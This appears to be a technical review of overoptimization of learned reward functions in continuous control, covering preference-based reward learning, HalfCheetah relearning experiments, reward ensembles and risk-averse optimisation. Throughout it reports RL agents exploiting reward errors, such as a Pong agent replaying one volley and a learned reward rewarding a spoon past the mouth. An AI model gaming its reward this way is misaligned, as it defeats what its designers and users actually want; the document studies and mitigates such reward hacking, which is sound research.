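# Regularising learned reward functions against overoptimization in continuous control: methods and where they fail

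## What overoptimization of a learned reward is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. A numerical reward scores the results of the agent's actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. For robots, the reward is often hard to specify. A programmer can write "distance travelled" in one line, but nobody has a formula for walking naturally or tidying a table, so researchers train a neural network on people's judgements, demonstrations or images to supply the reward. The network only approximates what the designer wants. An agent that trains on it for long enough tends to find behaviour that the network scores highly but the designer dislikes, and past some point more training makes the behaviour worse. This is called overoptimization. A regulariser is a term or constraint added to training that limits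 the learned reward or the agent's behaviour.

### A cheetah that should run

A common test case is HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged simulated animal that should run forwards. At each time step the state $s$ describes its body: joint angles, speeds and so on. The action $a$ is a list of six torques, one per joint, and each torque can take any value within a range, which is what makes this continuous control. (A board game offers a finite list of moves.) The policy $\pi$ turns a state into a probability distribution over actions. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number at every step, and the policy's return is the expected sum of those numbers, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that shrinks later ones:

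$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Every experiment on overoptimization of a learned reward involves two rewards. The true reward $R^*$ represents what the designer wants. In HalfCheetah, researchers use the simulator's own reward (roughly, forward speed minus a penalty for large torques) as $R^*$ and hide it from the agent. The agent trains on the proxy reward $\hat R$ instead.

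The occupancy measure $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. A policy's return is its average reward under this measure, divided by $1-\gamma$, so an error in the learned reward matters only at the states and actions the policy visits. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a policy's misalignment as the average of $|\hat R - R^*|$ under this measure; proxy and true return can differ by at most that average divided by $1-\gamma$. A reward network may be badly wrong about a cheetah lying on its back without affecting the policy's return estimate, as long as the cheetah stays on its feet. But training changes the policy, and therefore which states and actions count in the average.

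### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Its loop has four steps, which they ran side by side:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces recordings.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks the better one, or a tie, or "can't compare".
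3. Supervised learning fits the reward network $\hat r$ to all the labels so far.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to collect more of $\hat r$, and the updated policy produces the next recordings.

The fitting step needs a link between rewards and choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests, supplies it. The probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ depends on the summed reward of each:

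$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

If the network's rewards sum to 5 on one clip and 3 on the other, the formula predicts that the person picks the first with probability 0.88. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and labels,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big(y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

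where $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the person chose the second, and one half for a tie. In the example, a person who picks the first clip adds 0.13 to the loss. A person who picks the second adds 2.13, and the network's parameters shift accordingly.

This loss depends only on differences in reward between clips, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes no prediction for clips of equal length. The labels therefore don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to zero mean and constant spread. The loss also has no term for states and actions that appear in no clip.

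With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. The same paper also contains an early case of overoptimization. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In their clearest example, an agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over. Collecting new labels during training helps because they cover the states the policy has newly reached.

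*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) is the standard baseline for this online setting, where labels arrive during training. It changed the loop in three ways. Before any labelling, the agent explores with a bonus for states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. The policy then trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Whenever the reward network changes, the program recomputes the rewards for all stored experience. On three locomotion tasks, one of them a running cheetah, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons reached the same true return as SAC trained on the true reward.

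Rewards can be learned from demonstrations and images as well as from preferences. With demonstrations, the learner searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the agent's current behaviour. With images, a network is trained to score camera pictures. *CriticHack* (2026), an evaluation of such visual rewards, lists three ways to do this: from videos of people, from estimates of how close a picture is to a goal, and from matching pictures to language.

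### Two curves

Overoptimization is easiest to see in a plot of a policy's proxy return and true return against the amount of training. Early on, both rise. The proxy return keeps rising because the algorithm optimizes it, while the true return flattens and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) describes this as the usual pattern in language models when the learned reward stays fixed.

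Definitions of overoptimization differ in strictness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only when more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies a similar test to a single update from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, which must raise the proxy return and lower the true return. A looser definition also includes cases where the true return only stalls. This definition suits robot experiments better because their returns are noisy and a plateau can be hard to tell from a slow decline.

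The measured version of this plot comes from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford to ask people for a true score at every stage of training. They declared one reward model with 6 billion parameters to be the truth (the "gold" model), used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. For the horizontal axis they took $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-$n$ sampling (draw $n$ answers, keep the proxy's favourite) and one for reinforcement learning:

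$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Further optimisation starts to hurt where the derivative is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they then extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$.

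Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation, so $d$ is not comparable between the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve, and the curve did not improve. They note that this result may depend on their training settings.

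The gap between the two curves can also widen without overoptimization. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each unit of proxy reward gained by selection then raises the true reward by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ on average, or half a unit when the variances are equal. As selection gets stronger, the gap grows indefinitely, but the true reward also keeps rising. The gold scores eventually fell, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

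A similar plot now exists for robots. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies a planner instead of a trained policy. At each step, the planner samples 256 candidate action sequences around a policy cloned from data, scores them with a learned reward, and executes the first action of a weighted average of the sequences. A temperature sets how strongly the weights favour the top scores. On HalfCheetah with crowd-sourced labels, harder search cut the true return from 480 to 262, below the 412 that the cloned policy achieved without search. When the planner used the true reward, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980.

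Their drawer-opening task gives a starker result. One author labelled 300 pairs of clips, and 97.6% of the labels that were not ties matched the true ranking. With the reward learned from these labels, the weakest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20. Across the main tasks, the learned rewards correctly predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out labels, so a good score on held-out comparisons does not guarantee that a reward will remain reliable when optimised.

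### Why continuous control makes it easy

A reward network for the cheetah outputs a number for any state and any six torques. The labels constrain that number only near the clips people saw, and the network extrapolates everywhere else. Even with just ten levels per torque, each state has a million possible actions, and 700 comparisons between short clips cover a tiny fraction of them.

The optimizer can reach behaviour that no person has judged. SAC trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action, and then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. It does not check whether a person ever judged anything similar. When the reward network underestimates the reward for some behaviour, the agent avoids that behaviour and the error does little harm, but when the network overestimates the reward, the agent learns to pursue it. Training therefore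 selects for overestimates, even if errors in both directions are equally common.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in a systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Optimising a wrongly learned reward drove the policy away from the reward's training data, towards high learned reward and low true reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) observed the spurious peaks directly in a toy world with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The agent that gathered the clips rarely left that room, and single reward networks sometimes gave the outer room higher rewards than anything in the data. That world has a finite number of states, so the problem does not require continuous actions, but they make the unlabelled region much larger and give the optimizer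 a smooth path into it.

### Where a regulariser can act

There are three places to intervene between the labels and the final behaviour: the reward model, the policy and the value estimates.

Researchers can change the reward model by adding a penalty to its training loss, or by training several networks (a reward ensemble) and lowering the reward where they disagree. Lowering an estimate where data are thin is called pessimism. A simulated cheetah that tries a gait unlike any in the training clips then receives less reward than a single network would give it.

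A constraint on the policy leaves the learned reward as it is and charges for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for example one cloned from demonstrations:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\hat R}(\pi) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With KL divergence as $D$, the penalty is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the actions the policy takes. Chi-squared divergence instead averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and subtracts one. An action that the trained policy takes 100 times as often as the reference adds about 4.6 per use to the KL average and 100 to the chi-squared average, so chi-squared penalises rare behaviour that has become common much more heavily. $D$ can also compare occupancy measures instead of action distributions. This matters when small changes in torque, each lightly penalised, add up to put a simulated cheetah in a completely different position.

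Value estimates are the critic's predictions of future return. They can be too high even when the reward is correct, especially when the agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, and cannot test its actions. Conservative offline algorithms hold down the estimated value of actions that appear rarely or never in the recordings. How much this reduces the learned policy's performance depends on coverage, which is how well the recordings represent the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

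### Benchmarks and scripted teachers

Most of the evidence comes from five collections of simulated tasks. MuJoCo, the name in the first row, is a physics simulator.

| Suite | What it contains | Usual measure of true performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gym MuJoCo | Locomotion: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and others | Return |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Locomotion and other control, such as Cheetah-run and Walker-walk | Return |
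| Meta-World | Robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button | Success rate |
| D4RL | Fixed recordings for offline learning | Return of the policy trained on them |
| Robosuite | Robot-arm tasks, such as lifting and stacking | Success rate |

D4RL needs some care, because offline algorithms can do well on some of its recordings even when the reward is wrong.

Human labels are slow and expensive, so most experiments use a scripted teacher, a program that compares two clips by their true reward and answers in the person's place. A perfect scripted teacher is unrealistically good. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around teachers with specific faults:

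- Oracle has none, and always prefers the clip with more true reward.
- Stoc draws its answer at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so close calls often go the wrong way.
- Mistake flips 10% of the labels.
- Skip discards a pair when neither clip earns much reward.
- Equal declares a tie when the two sums are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of each clip.

The Equal teacher's threshold for a tie scales with the agent's average return. *RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy preferences, reuses these teachers and gives the threshold as $\frac{H}{T} R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$, where $H$ is the clip length, $T$ the episode length and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the policy's current average return. For 50-step clips from 1,000-step episodes with an average return of 600, any difference below 3 counts as a tie.

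In *B-Pref*, PEBBLE and an older baseline did fairly well with teachers whose labels were correct, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On a four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than Oracle. Real labels can be worse than a 10% error rate suggests. Bakshi and Bose's crowd-sourced labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% of cheetah pairs and 64% of hopper pairs, with ties making up 10–15%.

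A scripted teacher also uses information that a person cannot see. The Gym rewards penalize large torques, which are invisible on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. The "true reward" in a benchmark is itself a convention that may not match what people want, and a policy can exploit it. In the PEBBLE experiments, an agent trained on the Walker task's hand-written reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, and Lee and colleagues needed 200 human comparisons to get a walk that used both legs.

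### What a final score leaves out

Researchers can plot the true-return curve because the simulator has a hand-written reward function. For a physical robot on a task that no formula captures, the only substitute is to go back to people and ask them to judge the new behaviour.

Even in simulation, many papers plot only one of the two curves. The main learning curves for PEBBLE show true return or success rate, and the headline metric in *B-Pref* is true return as a fraction of what the same kind of agent achieves when it trains on the true reward. A method that finishes at 0.6 on that scale may have plateaued there along with its proxy return, in which case the problem is in the reinforcement learning. Or it may have reached 0.9 and then fallen while the proxy return kept rising, which is overoptimization. A regulariser that raises the final figure to 0.8 could have fixed either problem.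 Plotting true return throughout training would reveal the fall, but true return can also fall because training is unstable, in which case the proxy return falls with it.

The proxy curve is often missing partly because the reward network keeps changing in the online loop, so a return of 300 under an early version can't be compared with a return of 300 under a later one. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring every saved policy with the final network, or by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch (relearning).

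A control run with the true reward is just as useful, because harder search can lower the true return even when there is no learned reward to overoptimize. In Bakshi and Bose's hopper experiment, harder search on the learned reward cut the true return from 468 to 356. The same search on the true reward also cut it, from 575 to 396, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead, too few to detect that the hopper was about to fall over.

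## Retraining an agent on a frozen learned reward in HalfCheetah

A good reward function should work for any agent that trains on it, including one that starts from nothing. In 2017 a reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Most later work on preferences left that question open, because it scored only the agent that had trained alongside the reward. McKinney and colleagues tested the reward itself in January 2023 by freezing it and training new agents on it. (Researchers who learn rewards from demonstrations had already run tests of this kind.)

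### Sampler and relearner

The sampler is the agent inside the preference loop, and it supplies the clips for labelling. The relearner is a new agent with random initial weights. It trains on the final learned reward, which stays fixed, and nobody labels its behaviour. Researchers then score both agents on the true reward.

A sampler can do well on a learned reward that is inadequate for training a relearner. The sampler trains on successive versions of the reward. An early version gets the cheetah moving, later versions make it faster, and the final version only has to keep it running well. The relearner starts from scratch with only the final version, which therefore has to reward progress through all of those stages.

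McKinney and colleagues trained both agents using soft actor-critic with the same settings. A scripted teacher sampled its answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, like Lee and colleagues' Stoc teacher. Each reward-learning run had 50 labelling rounds of 40 comparisons, 2,000 in total, between randomly chosen 50-step clips. The reward was a single network that took the state, action and next state as input. The study's version of HalfCheetah adds the robot's horizontal position to the observation, so the network's input included everything the true reward depends on.

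They varied only the RL budget, the total number of steps the sampler takes during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million. The sampler trains for about 20,000 steps between labelling rounds at the 1 million budget and about 160,000 at the 8 million budget. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward, for 50 relearning runs in total.

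Larger budgets raised the sampler's true return but lowered the relearner's. Choosing rewards by the sampler's return, as most papers do, would have selected the worst ones for training a new agent.

### Is the data to blame?

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of clips causes this. After ten labelling rounds, the sampler has trained for about 200,000 steps under the smallest budget and 1.6 million under the largest. With the largest budget, the cheetah therefore runs well from an early round, and later clips mostly show good running. In the example datasets they plot, the clips from the 8-million-step budget cluster at high true reward, while those from the 1-million-step budget spread over the whole range. A network trained on the 8-million-step dataset gets many labels that help it distinguish fast running from slightly faster running, but few that cover the behaviour between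 flailing and running. A relearner starts out flailing, so it most needs correct rewards for that intermediate behaviour.

The experiment gives fairly strong evidence for part of this explanation, that something about the clips made the rewards worse. The number of labels, the network and its training schedule were the same at every budget, so the budget could affect the final reward only through the clips the sampler supplied and the running averages that normalise the network's inputs and outputs.

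It doesn't establish which property of the clips was responsible. A highly trained sampler may also produce clips with less varied postures and gaits, and this kind of teacher labels pairs of similar clips more noisily. A direct test would fit rewards to different mixtures of early and late clips from the same sampler, with the number of labels fixed, and train relearners on each reward. McKinney and colleagues did not run this test, and they present their explanation as a hypothesis.

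The HalfCheetah curves show only true return, so it's also unclear whether the relearners overoptimized the learned reward. A relearner could have found a strange movement that the network scored highly. Or it could have got stuck because the reward gave an untrained agent no useful direction, in which case its proxy return would have been low too. Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour might prevent the first failure, but would do little for an agent that is already stuck.

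One way to tell them apart is to compare the learned reward's scores for the failed agent and for an agent trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues did this with rewards fitted to 52,326 preferences. The learned rewards consistently gave higher scores to the policies trained on them, even though those policies had much lower true returns, so the failure came from the rewards. In a robot-feeding task, for example, the learned reward favoured a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a low absolute distance, so a spoon that went past the mouth could keep gaining reward.

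McKinney and colleagues also report a null result from a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. As the sampler's budget grew, both agents improved and then levelled off, with the relearners slightly ahead, and the relearners' returns did not decline significantly. But the learned reward got worse by another measure, its EPIC distance from the true reward, which began to rise after 400,000 steps. This distance ignores differences in scale and certain bonuses that don't change the best policy.

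McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a small world either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. Unlike in HalfCheetah, they calculated the relearner's policy in the grid directly from the learned reward, without trial and error, so it couldn't suffer from poor guidance during early attempts. The null result is therefore compatible with their explanation of HalfCheetah but doesn't independently support it, and the evidence for the reversal still comes from one simulated robot with a very simple true reward.

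### The 2017 ablations

Christiano and colleagues had already found some of this when they removed parts of their method one at a time. On the MuJoCo robot tasks, they averaged five runs per variant, each with 700 scripted labels. The "no online queries" variant, which also produced the endless Pong volleys, performed poorly because the reward network was trained only on behaviour from early in training and then had to score a policy that had since changed.

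The gap was the opposite in HalfCheetah with a large budget, where the labels mostly covered skilled behaviour and the new agent was a beginner. In both cases the agent had to pass through behaviour that the labels hardly covered.

The other two ablations are less informative. "No ensemble" replaced the group of reward networks with a single one, but it also replaced disagreement-based selection of clips with random selection, so its results have to be compared with those of a separate "random queries" variant. "No regularisation" removed the penalty on large network weights but kept dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Christiano and colleagues plot learning curves for both on the robot tasks but draw no conclusion from either in their discussion. They do discuss two further changes, reporting that fitting the reward to comparisons worked much better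 than fitting it to numerical scores, and that single frames needed significantly more comparisons than clips to give the same results.

All these curves are for the policy trained alongside the reward, so they could easily not show the effect of a component that matters only to a new agent. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, for example, an ensemble barely changed the samplers but removed the relearning failures.

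### A frozen reward in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the closest earlier test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine video games with expert demonstrations and 6,800 scripted preference labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps. For each game, they then froze the reward network from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

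The new agent, trained on the finished reward, did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained with the live reward, though one might expect a finished reward to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore.

The curves here show the predicted reward rising sharply while the game score collapsed, so this was overoptimization. Ibarz and colleagues trace part of the problem to timing. Their networks matched the true reward fairly well over 1,000 steps but more coarsely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. Choosing the best run for each game should, if anything, have favoured the frozen rewards.

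The Atari agents choose from 18 actions and see only pixels, so the result doesn't transfer directly to HalfCheetah's six continuous torques. But it does show that labelling throughout training doesn't guarantee a reward that is safe to reuse. Ibarz and colleagues spread their labels over the whole run, and three of the nine rewards still failed.

### Why continued labelling acts as a regulariser

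Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. While labels were still coming in, the score sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. If, for example, the cheetah finds that sliding on its back earns a high learned reward, it slides more often, and sliding appears in more of the clips shown to the teacher. The teacher prefers the clips with running, so the next update lowers the reward for sliding and the policy moves away from it.

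Labelling limits how far the policy can follow an error before the reward changes, even though the loss has no penalty term. This limit is loose because a round of labelling can miss a rare exploit. If 1% of the clips show the exploit and a round contains 40 randomly chosen pairs, the chance that at least one of the 80 clips shows it is about 55%. One label may also not be enough to correct the reward network, so a rare exploit can survive for several rounds.

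New labels also correct the reward mainly around the sampler's current behaviour. In HalfCheetah, the sampler reached a higher true return with 40 comparisons every 160,000 steps than with more frequent labelling, but the resulting rewards were worse for training new agents. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that recent behaviour would carry enough weight. This helps keep the reward accurate as the sampler changes, but it discards labels that a new agent might need.

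The labels have to be right. The people who labelled Pong and Breakout for Ibarz and colleagues cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball for an easy hit on the restart. More labels of the same kind would reinforce this mistake.

Collecting human comparisons in 2017 took modest amounts of time and money. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, at which their full set of 6,800 takes about nine hours.

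The timing of the labels is harder to manage than their total number. People have to be available throughout training, and the policy keeps changing between their sessions. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human feedback, annotators labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps in that time. Christiano and colleagues also reduced the labelling rate during training. On the robot tasks it halved by 2 million steps and would be down to a fifth of its initial value by 8 million, so the safeguard weakened as the policy became better at finding errors in the learned reward. Once labelling stops, even the sampler is training on a frozen reward.

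### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No direct repeat of the HalfCheetah design seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but three newer experiments bear on parts of it.

The most practical one uses real robot arms. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate, from recent camera images and a task description, the probability that an attempt will succeed. They compared a fixed version of this reward with one they periodically updated on the policy's new attempts. Under conditions unlike those in training, updating improved success by 15–20% over the fixed reward. The only labels are success or failure at the end of each attempt, which usually take less effort to collect than comparisons of clips.

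This supports updating the reward network, though not necessarily as a cure for exploitation. Wu and colleagues define the reward as the chance of success under the current policy, so when the policy improves, the correct reward for the same half-finished grasp changes. A fixed network therefore becomes outdated even if it had no errors to exploit, and success rates alone can't show whether updating helps by correcting exploited errors or by keeping the reward current.

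*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) bears more closely on data coverage. It trained a simulated robot-arm policy using only rewards from a learned success detector, though the simulator's true reward gave the strongest results. A detector trained on 5,000 attempts from one saved policy, which succeeded about 45% of the time, had low recall: it missed many genuine successes. Detectors trained on attempts from two policies, with success rates of about 45% and 70%, had high recall. When a detector misses successes, the policy gets no reward for those attempts, which is more likely to stall its learning than to lead it into an exploit.

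*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* shows a case where updating the learned reward is the danger. Its modified HalfCheetah adds a false bonus to the reward, meant to imitate a failing speed sensor, when the robot's front tip is low and its speed is high. A reward network trained on the observed rewards without any check would learn this bonus too. For each surprising new step of experience, the method therefore forecasts how the agent would behave after training with and without that step. It scores both forecasts with its current reward and value networks, and discards the step if learning from it would lower the score. In all seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, agents with this filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while agents without it exploited the false rewards.

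The network learned from numerical rewards rather than preferences and kept changing throughout training, so this wasn't a relearning test. But the experiment does add a condition to the case for online labelling, which is that the new labels must come from a source the agent's behaviour can't corrupt.

### If only the sampler is deployed

If the sampler runs well, its designers can avoid all these relearning failures by deploying it and discarding the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably in the exact environment where it trained. But they argue that such a method learns a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid, and shouldn't count as learning a reward function.

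The reply holds when someone has checked the sampler's behaviour, its weights stay fixed, and the robot keeps working under the same conditions. In that case, a relearner's poor performance is not evidence that the deployed sampler is bad. The 8-million-step budget was the better choice for a designer who needs only one HalfCheetah policy for one unchanging environment.

It stops holding once anything else depends on the reward. A team may want to use the reward to train a larger network, switch to a better algorithm, or control a robot with heavier legs. Lee and colleagues say their benchmark did not explore robustness to new dynamics and new starting states in depth, so a high score on it offers little reassurance. Training the sampler further without new labels is also risky, although a skilled sampler at least starts in the region the labels cover best.

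Offline preference learning takes its labels from a fixed set of recordings and collects no new clips that could expose the reward's mistakes, so every policy trains on a frozen reward from its first step.

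## Averaging and penalising with ensembles of reward models

New labels can't correct a frozen reward model, so any sign of error has to come from the model's own outputs. A single network's score doesn't show how well the labels support it, since the network may output 4.0 both for an action that appears in a thousand clips and for one that appears in none. The networks in a reward ensemble should agree where the labels determine the reward. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, so the spread of their scores is a rough measure of how much they are extrapolating.

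### Building an ensemble

Comparing the networks is useful only if they differ. One way to make them differ is bootstrapping. From 700 labelled comparisons, each network gets its own 700 random draws with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and about 37% are left out. McKinney and colleagues build their ensembles this way. Coste and colleagues give every network the same data, because reward models trained on less data predict preferences worse. Their networks differ only in random seed, which sets the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

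The scores also need a common scale. Because comparisons don't fix the zero point, one network may score ordinary steps around 1 and another around 50. The lowest score would then nearly always come from the first network, whatever the cheetah did. McKinney and colleagues therefore normalise each network's scores separately before combining them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this problem is worse for language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so each network can add a different constant for every prompt, which makes a minimum or median across networks meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, so that all the networks' rewards move towards the same zero point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the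 data distribution* (2026) subtracts each member's average score on other data for the same prompt, then also takes a minimum over members. In robot control, the two clips usually start from different states, so each network has only one free constant, which ordinary normalisation removes.

### Three ways to combine the scores

With $k$ networks $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the combined reward for a state and action can be the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

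$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\sigma$$

Suppose five networks score a familiar action 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and an unfamiliar one 4.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The true reward of the unfamiliar action is about 0.2, so the first network greatly overestimates it. In the last column of the table, all five networks make the same mistake and score the unfamiliar action 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0.

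| Rule | Familiar action | Unfamiliar, one network wrong | Unfamiliar, all five wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First network alone | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.94 | −0.50 | 3.94 |

An agent using the first network alone would choose the unfamiliar action. Under the mean, the two actions tie, and the unfamiliar action would score higher if the wrong score were 4.1 instead of 4.0. The minimum and the penalised mean both score the familiar action much higher. If all five networks make the same error, every rule scores the unfamiliar action higher, and the penalty on it is no larger than on the familiar one, because disagreement reveals only errors that differ between members.

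Pessimism can also reject good behaviour. Suppose the unfamiliar action really were worth 4.0, with the first network right and the other four wrong. The scores would be the same, and the minimum and the penalised mean would still steer the agent away from the action.

Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance rather than the standard deviation. For the disputed action, the variance is 2.26 and the standard deviation is 1.50, so the two rules behave similarly here. But multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the standard deviation by ten and the variance by a hundred, so a $\lambda$ tuned for the variance penalty on one reward scale is wrong on another.

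### The "stay inside" gridworld

McKinney and colleagues tested the plain mean in the two-room world where single networks had produced false peaks. The experiment is tabular, not continuous, and the agent moves between the cells of a 20-by-20 grid. A wall with a gap two cells wide separates the outer room from the inner one, and the true reward per cell ranges from −1 to +10. The sampler trained for 500,000 steps while a scripted teacher compared 2,500 pairs of 30-step clips.

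One experiment used 20 random seeds to compare a single reward network with an ensemble of five. The samplers did about equally well either way. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

Averaging alone made the repair, since no disagreement penalty was used. Each network had its own random peaks in the rarely visited outer room, and averaging flattened them. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation of the error to $1/\sqrt5$, or about 45%, of a single network's. The labels support the inner room's reward, so averaging leaves it roughly unchanged, and a false peak is less likely to exceed it.

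The grid probably flatters the method. Its reward networks receive the agent's position as a list of zeros with a single one marking the cell. A cell that never appears in the clips has its own input weights, which the labels never adjust, so its score depends heavily on the random starting values, and these differ between networks. A cheetah's joint angles vary smoothly instead, and networks fitted to similar labels may continue the same trend beyond the data. If the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

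$$\sigma_e^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the error of one member. With $\rho = 0.5$, five networks still have 77% of a single network's error, and no number of networks gets it below 71%.

McKinney and colleagues didn't try an ensemble in HalfCheetah, so their work doesn't show whether one would have kept those relearners from failing. The 2017 "no ensemble" ablation doesn't show this either.

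### Hedging between reward functions

Evidence from continuous control comes from Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method, PG-BROIL, replaces the handful of networks with a posterior: a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability of being the right one given the preferences. It then maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J_R(\pi)\big] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big]$$

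The first term is the policy's return averaged over the candidates. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over only the worst $1-\alpha$ share of them. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it covers the 5% of probability under which the policy does worst. Each update has four steps:

1. The policy acts and produces recordings.
2. Every candidate reward function scores the same recordings, which gives the policy one estimated return per candidate.
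3. The program finds the threshold that marks off the worst candidates.
4. The policy update gives those candidates extra weight.

With $w = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, a candidate in the worst group has a weight of $0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8$ per unit of probability, six times the weight of 0.8 for the others. The robot needs no extra experience, since the candidates only rescore existing recordings.

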